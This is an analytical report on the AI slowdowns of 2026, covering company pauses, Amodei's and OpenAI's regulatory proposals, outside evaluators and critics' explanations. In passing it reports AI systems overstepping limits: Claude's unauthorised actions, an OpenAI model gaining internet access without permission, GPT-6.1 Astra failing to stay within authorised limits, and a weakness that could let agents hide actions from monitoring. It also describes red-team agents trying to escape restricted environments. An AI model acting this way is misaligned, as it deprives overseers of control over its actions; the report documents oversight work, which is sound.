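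California law may also have discouraged firm pledges. It now requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a strict pledge can become a legal duty. This probably explains little of Anthropic's change, because the company addresses California's requirements in a separate document.

Investment, competition and model capability all increased over the same years, and only two companies' promises changed in ways that are easy to compare. The record therefore can't show how much of the weakening was due to investment. The wording of a policy is also an imperfect guide to what a company will do. Anthropic, for example, delayed a training run nine months after it dropped its promise to pause.

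## The slowdowns of 2026

Before Anthropic announced its six-week delay, it and OpenAI had held back models or stopped some of their work several times that year. The table lists these steps in order. None covered all of a company's work.

| Date | Company | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Length | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview | Use by about 150 organisations | Its skill at finding security flaws | Two months, until a safeguarded version | No matching step known |
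| June | Anthropic, on US government orders | Some access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Training of an unreleased model | Both models' capabilities | Until Anthropic added safeguards | No matching step known |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Work outside those runs | Security after the July attack | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Anthropic also paused some training |
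| August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Training of another unreleased model | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Several weeks | OpenAI also paused some training |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security tests | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Frontier training, from 1 October | The model fell short of safety standards | Still held back on 18 November | Google and Anthropic released new models |
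| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, and full internal use of one | Safety work | Better detection of misuse | No end date | Amazon presented a new open model |

### Restricted release and a government order

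In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws in critical software and potentially exploit them. At first only certain government agencies, financial institutions and major software providers could use it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations had this early access. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

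Anthropic had already paid to train the model and could still release it more widely later, an option it would have lost by publishing the weights. In June it launched a public version, Fable 5, and a restricted one, Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains, but an older, weaker model answers when filters detect that someone is asking Fable 5 about certain topics. The filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic set them cautiously and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless questions, which is close to the preference for false alarms over missed dangers in Peterson's version of the precautionary principle.

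The US government was still worried and restricted access to both models that month. It lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added better filters, and later restored access to Mythos 5 for a smaller group of users. This is the only step in the table that a government imposed. It resembled the European Commission's idea of a provisional measure, because officials restricted specific products over a specific danger and relaxed the restriction once the company had dealt with part of it. American officials evidently can hold back a frontier model when they want to, even though the administration has mostly let developers police themselves.

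Restricting a release does not slow the development of the next model. Anthropic finished training another, unreleased model in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Requests for a way to pause

In June, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and his colleague Marina Favaro proposed giving the world the option of a global pause that the participants could verify. They did not promise that Anthropic would pause in the meantime.

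Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor who used to advise Meta, doubted that a pause would work for Chinese companies or for models that anyone can download. The Executive Brief reports that he thought a narrower agreement might be possible, in which companies slowed the release of models to consumers but kept developing them. Outsiders could easily check such an agreement, since anyone can see when a product goes on sale. But it would not cover models that companies use only internally, which were involved in some of the year's most worrying incidents.

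More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this to mean controlling when developers in one country or worldwide can build AI above a specified capability level.

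Critics objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could, in theory, stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Most signatories could fairly reply that an engineer can't delay a company's model and that a company that waits alone may lose its lead. The objection was harder for Amodei to answer because he ran one of the companies and could delay at least some of its work, as he did four months later.

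### August, when two companies slowed at once

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise tasks for rewards. The pause covered training that prepared its latest models for release, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

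Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. The two companies had each slowed down mainly because of problems with their own models, so August is poor evidence that either would slow down because the other had.

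The lull was also partial. Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in August or September and released new versions of Fable and Mythos in early September.

### OpenAI's 11 days

OpenAI stopped again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet without permission. Some news reports date the incident to 2 September and others to 20 September. The later date fits OpenAI's account of the pause, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

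In the earlier worked example, a pause was valuable only for the information it provided. OpenAI learned from this one by having teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research environments. The agents found weaknesses the company had not known about, which it repaired. It also tightened its monitoring and improved its ability to shut models down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now describes training frontier models without live internet access as the responsible approach, so the pause led to a lasting change in how the company works.

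It is harder to judge whether 11 days was long enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide some of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

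At the end of September, OpenAI was reported to have also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The decision is notable because a company has the strongest financial reason to go ahead just before release. However, the model's name suggests an upgrade rather than a new generation, so OpenAI may have given up less revenue than if it had shelved an entirely new model.

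### Amodei's plan of September

Amodei published his first plan on 12 September, before OpenAI's second pause. It had three steps:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
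3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States keeps its controls on exports to China.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He does not think companies and governments have to take the steps strictly in order.

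*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. By the end of the month, several had also signed the voluntary White House accord. But eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

### The November plan and what Anthropic did itself

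Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, set out five principles for a federal law. The table compares them with what Anthropic was already doing and is based mainly on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training and internal use as well as release, and public reports of serious incidents | Publishing risk reports |
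| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or approved outsiders, with power to block training, internal use or release | Letting outsiders test some models |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's | Working with its first evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Trying out a wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Safety standards that rise with capability, and power to block models that fall short | Delaying pretraining by at least six weeks |

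Amodei wants the law to apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He would let states pass stricter rules, and companies that followed the law would still be liable for harm they carelessly caused. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that he also considered limiting the computing power companies could use to improve their models, but preferred standards tied to capability, with a regulator setting the levels.

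Anthropic delayed pretraining to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that handled pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models. The company was moving more than 100 others. It also began to require tightly restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models.

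The staff moves may matter more than the delay. A company can make up for lost weeks by working faster afterwards, but that's harder with fewer people. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

### Fourteen days or ninety

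Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to newly trained models that advance the frontier. The company finished training unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October, or roughly one every one to two months. If each had advanced the frontier, a 14-day wait would have kept it out of capability research for between a quarter and half of the time before the next one was ready. A wait of 60 to 90 days would usually have lasted until the next model had finished training, so the earlier model could not have helped to improve it. Amodei wants to slow this process of models improving their successors.

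Researchers can also keep using older models while they wait. Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those estimates were right, they would lose about a week's work by going back to the older model for 14 days. The real loss is probably smaller, because the estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and Anthropic's overall progress has sped up far less than the reported productivity gains.

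The short wait still has some value as a trial, because Anthropic can learn which exceptions its safety teams need and how to stop people from getting around the rule. Amodei has said the number of days may increase, but if it stayed at 14, the rule would do little to slow recursive self-improvement.

### OpenAI's statement of the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published two principles of their own. They want to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence can become, with a limit that could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also want to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold.

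They proposed no number for any threshold and didn't explain who would enforce the limits or what would happen to a company that ignored them. Amodei also left out some numbers, including how capable a company's models must be before his law applies to it, but he proposed 60 to 90 days and a regulator with the power to block a model.

The two proposals also limit different things. Amodei's waiting period would limit how quickly models improve, while OpenAI's limits would cap how capable they could become. Under a cap, companies could develop models as fast as they liked until they reached it, and would have a strong reason to argue that they had not. Under a waiting period, a company could observe every wait and still eventually build something that nobody could control.

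OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare, according to UA.News. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that a model was monitorable, meaning people or software could reliably detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions.

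OpenAI also said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. The claim is plausible, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began. The lost time probably did only modest harm. If the nearest rival was three months away, the 11-day pause equaled about an eighth of that gap. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may well have hurt OpenAI more, because it lost a product it was about to sell.

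The heads of other companies also called for rules that week. Demis Hassabis supported British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, saw "no path forward without regulation". In Axios's account, they asked for government action but did not offer to delay work at their own companies.

### What outside evaluators could see

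Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The best evidence of what such access can achieve is an earlier 11-week METR investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's researchers interviewed staff and saw sensitive internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, described the investigation as separate from the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

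METR had much less information when it evaluated Opus 5.5 in September. It tested the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR (2026) did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds.

The longer investigation let METR disagree with Anthropic about one of those thresholds. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks from its July models to be low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that from her reading Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. METR could publish these views but could not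 make Anthropic delay anything.

Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for a company that wants the whole field to slow down, but a company protecting valuable trade secrets would give the same reason. Only an evaluator who had seen the removed evidence could judge which motive mattered more.

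Mowshowitz blames trade secret protection for the embedded evaluators' incomplete access. Amodei wants to make risk assessments compulsory, but Mowshowitz worries that a developer that cared only about satisfying the law could meet every requirement and reveal very little.

### Whether development slowed down

METR found that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, based partly on benchmark scores, which put the figure at 1.9. Development was still much faster than a year earlier during the period METR investigated, which included the August halts and Amodei's first essay. The investigation ended too soon to measure any effect of the November delay.

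By a rough calculation, if Anthropic made no progress at all for six weeks of a year, its average pace over that year would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7 times the old rate. Delays alone would return it to the old rate only if it made no progress for nearly 25 weeks a year. Six weeks of delay would actually slow it less than this calculation suggests, because smaller-scale research continues during a delay.

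METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with research and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Limits on the internal use of new models therefore address the main cause directly, while delaying pretraining does not. So the choice between 14 days and 60 to 90 days matters more for the pace of development than the six-week delay, which got most of the headlines.

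New products also kept coming out. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about ten weeks after the previous versions, which was slightly shorter than the earlier gap of about twelve weeks. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than 1,000 AI agents at once. Amodei had warned about badly behaved swarms two months earlier.

Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, said that "pacing is not like pausing" and that the company had tested the new models for longer and in more ways. Both accounts can be true if the models were ready earlier and the tests delayed their release. Anthropic then paused the general release of new frontier models by the end of the month, or at least announced that it had. The pause either began after 9 November or does not cover upgrades like Fable 5.2.

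Google backed Amodei's call in September but kept releasing Gemini 4 models that autumn, with no visible gap. The last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, came out 12 days before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, so the releases don't show how Google reacted to it. A better sign will be whether Google delays any of its own training in early 2027.

### Whether customers moved

A company that slows down could lose customers to one that doesn't. In September, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges had worried some startups that use their models. A startup that builds on Claude has good reason to worry, since its product improves when Claude does.

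There is no good public evidence yet that the slowdowns made customers leave a supplier rather than just worry about it. Such evidence would be hard to find because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all changed their products that autumn, so a customer who moved to Gemini might have done so for price or quality.

It is also too early for the November delay to have had that effect, because pretraining can take months and the delayed model would not have been on sale in December even without the delay. According to UA.News, Yahoo Finance expects that the effects could appear in the second half of 2027 if the delay lasts beyond January. So far, Anthropic has given up part of a future product but has not withdrawn anything its customers already use. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra affected customers sooner, because they would otherwise have had the model in October.

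### Restraint, or too little of it

Amodei and OpenAI both present the slowdowns as a real sacrifice. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. The strongest evidence for this view is that the companies went further than any law required. Anthropic delayed a model even though no recent accident had forced it to, and OpenAI held back one that was almost ready to sell.

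Others accept that the companies are sincere but think they are doing far too little. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's highest safety standards inadequate, and Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether. Some people inside the companies agree. Shortly before Amodei's second essay, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

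Measurements of the speed of development support these critics. The usual defence, that Anthropic cannot do more alone without losing its lead, is weaker for some measures than for others. A 60-day wait would hurt a company more than a 14-day wait, whereas giving evaluators full access would mainly require it to give up some secrecy.

### Self-interest

Several critics see financial motives. Some dismissed Anthropic's June proposal as cover for its share sale. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down would benefit the developers, because each more capable model costs far more than the last and a slower race would make it easier for investors to see a path to profit. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) similarly argues to shareholders that Anthropic could become more efficient by spending less of its computing budget on development.

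The need to save money is growing. By early December, AI companies and their suppliers had issued more than $500 billion of debt in 2026. Over the previous three months, the cost of insuring lenders against a default had risen by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, a shortfall about 80% larger than earlier forecasts.

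But a short delay saves Anthropic very little money, because most of its contracts are fixed. It would save more by ordering fewer chips in future, yet its orders were still growing that autumn, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to save money.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, opposes a slowdown. He has a financial interest too, since fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips. Almost everyone with detailed knowledge of the industry gains or loses from the pace of AI development, so pointing out a motive does not settle who is right.

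### Keeping competitors out

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to protect themselves. A large developer can spread the cost of audits and evaluators over a huge business, but a firm that makes many small, specialised models can't. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker.

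Sacks's argument depends on which companies the law would cover. If it covered only the handful that spend billions of dollars on a model, most startups would never have to pay for an audit. Amodei wants that, but he leaves the boundary to a regulator, so nobody can be sure where it would fall. If the boundary were a fixed level of capability, the law could also cover many more companies over time, as smaller ones learned to build models that only the leaders can build today. Exempting these smaller companies would leave a gap in safety, because a small model that anyone can download may also be dangerous.

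Critics found more reason for suspicion in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress became public. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including its section on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious. He argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas AI rules are being debated in public, and much of the public distrusts the industry.

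A rule can protect both the public and established companies. Drug trials keep many small firms out of the market, but few people would abolish the trials for that reason. The critics have a stronger case against requirements that cost a lot and add little safety, such as long reports that nobody checks.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation leads to different predictions about what Anthropic and OpenAI will do next.

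| Explanation | Who holds it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Real restraint | Amodei, Altman | Companies extend delays when safety work falls short, even as rivals gain |
| Too little to matter | Mowshowitz, Häggström, some staff | Capability keeps growing about as fast as before |
| Saving money | Albergotti | Companies order fewer chips and spend less on research, including safety |
| Keeping competitors out | Sacks, Le Pogam | Companies lobby for rules that smaller firms can't afford, and resist strict limits on themselves |

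More than one of these explanations could be true. A company might sincerely want to slow down, do too little, and still benefit from the savings. But saving money would be a poor explanation if Anthropic gave the chips and staff freed by the delay to safety research. Sacks's explanation would be more convincing if Anthropic supported a 90-day wait in Congress but argued for so many exceptions that the wait rarely applied.

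Evaluators could also check whether Anthropic was ready to start pretraining in November. A company that was still waiting for chips or data might describe an ordinary postponement as a precaution. Outsiders could not tell the difference, but someone with access to the company's internal schedules could do so quickly.

Anthropic's next decision is due in January. The company has promised to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, but it will judge that progress itself. If Anthropic let its embedded evaluators publish which improvements it had planned and which it had completed, outsiders could judge whether it had resumed because the work was finished or because it could no longer afford to wait.
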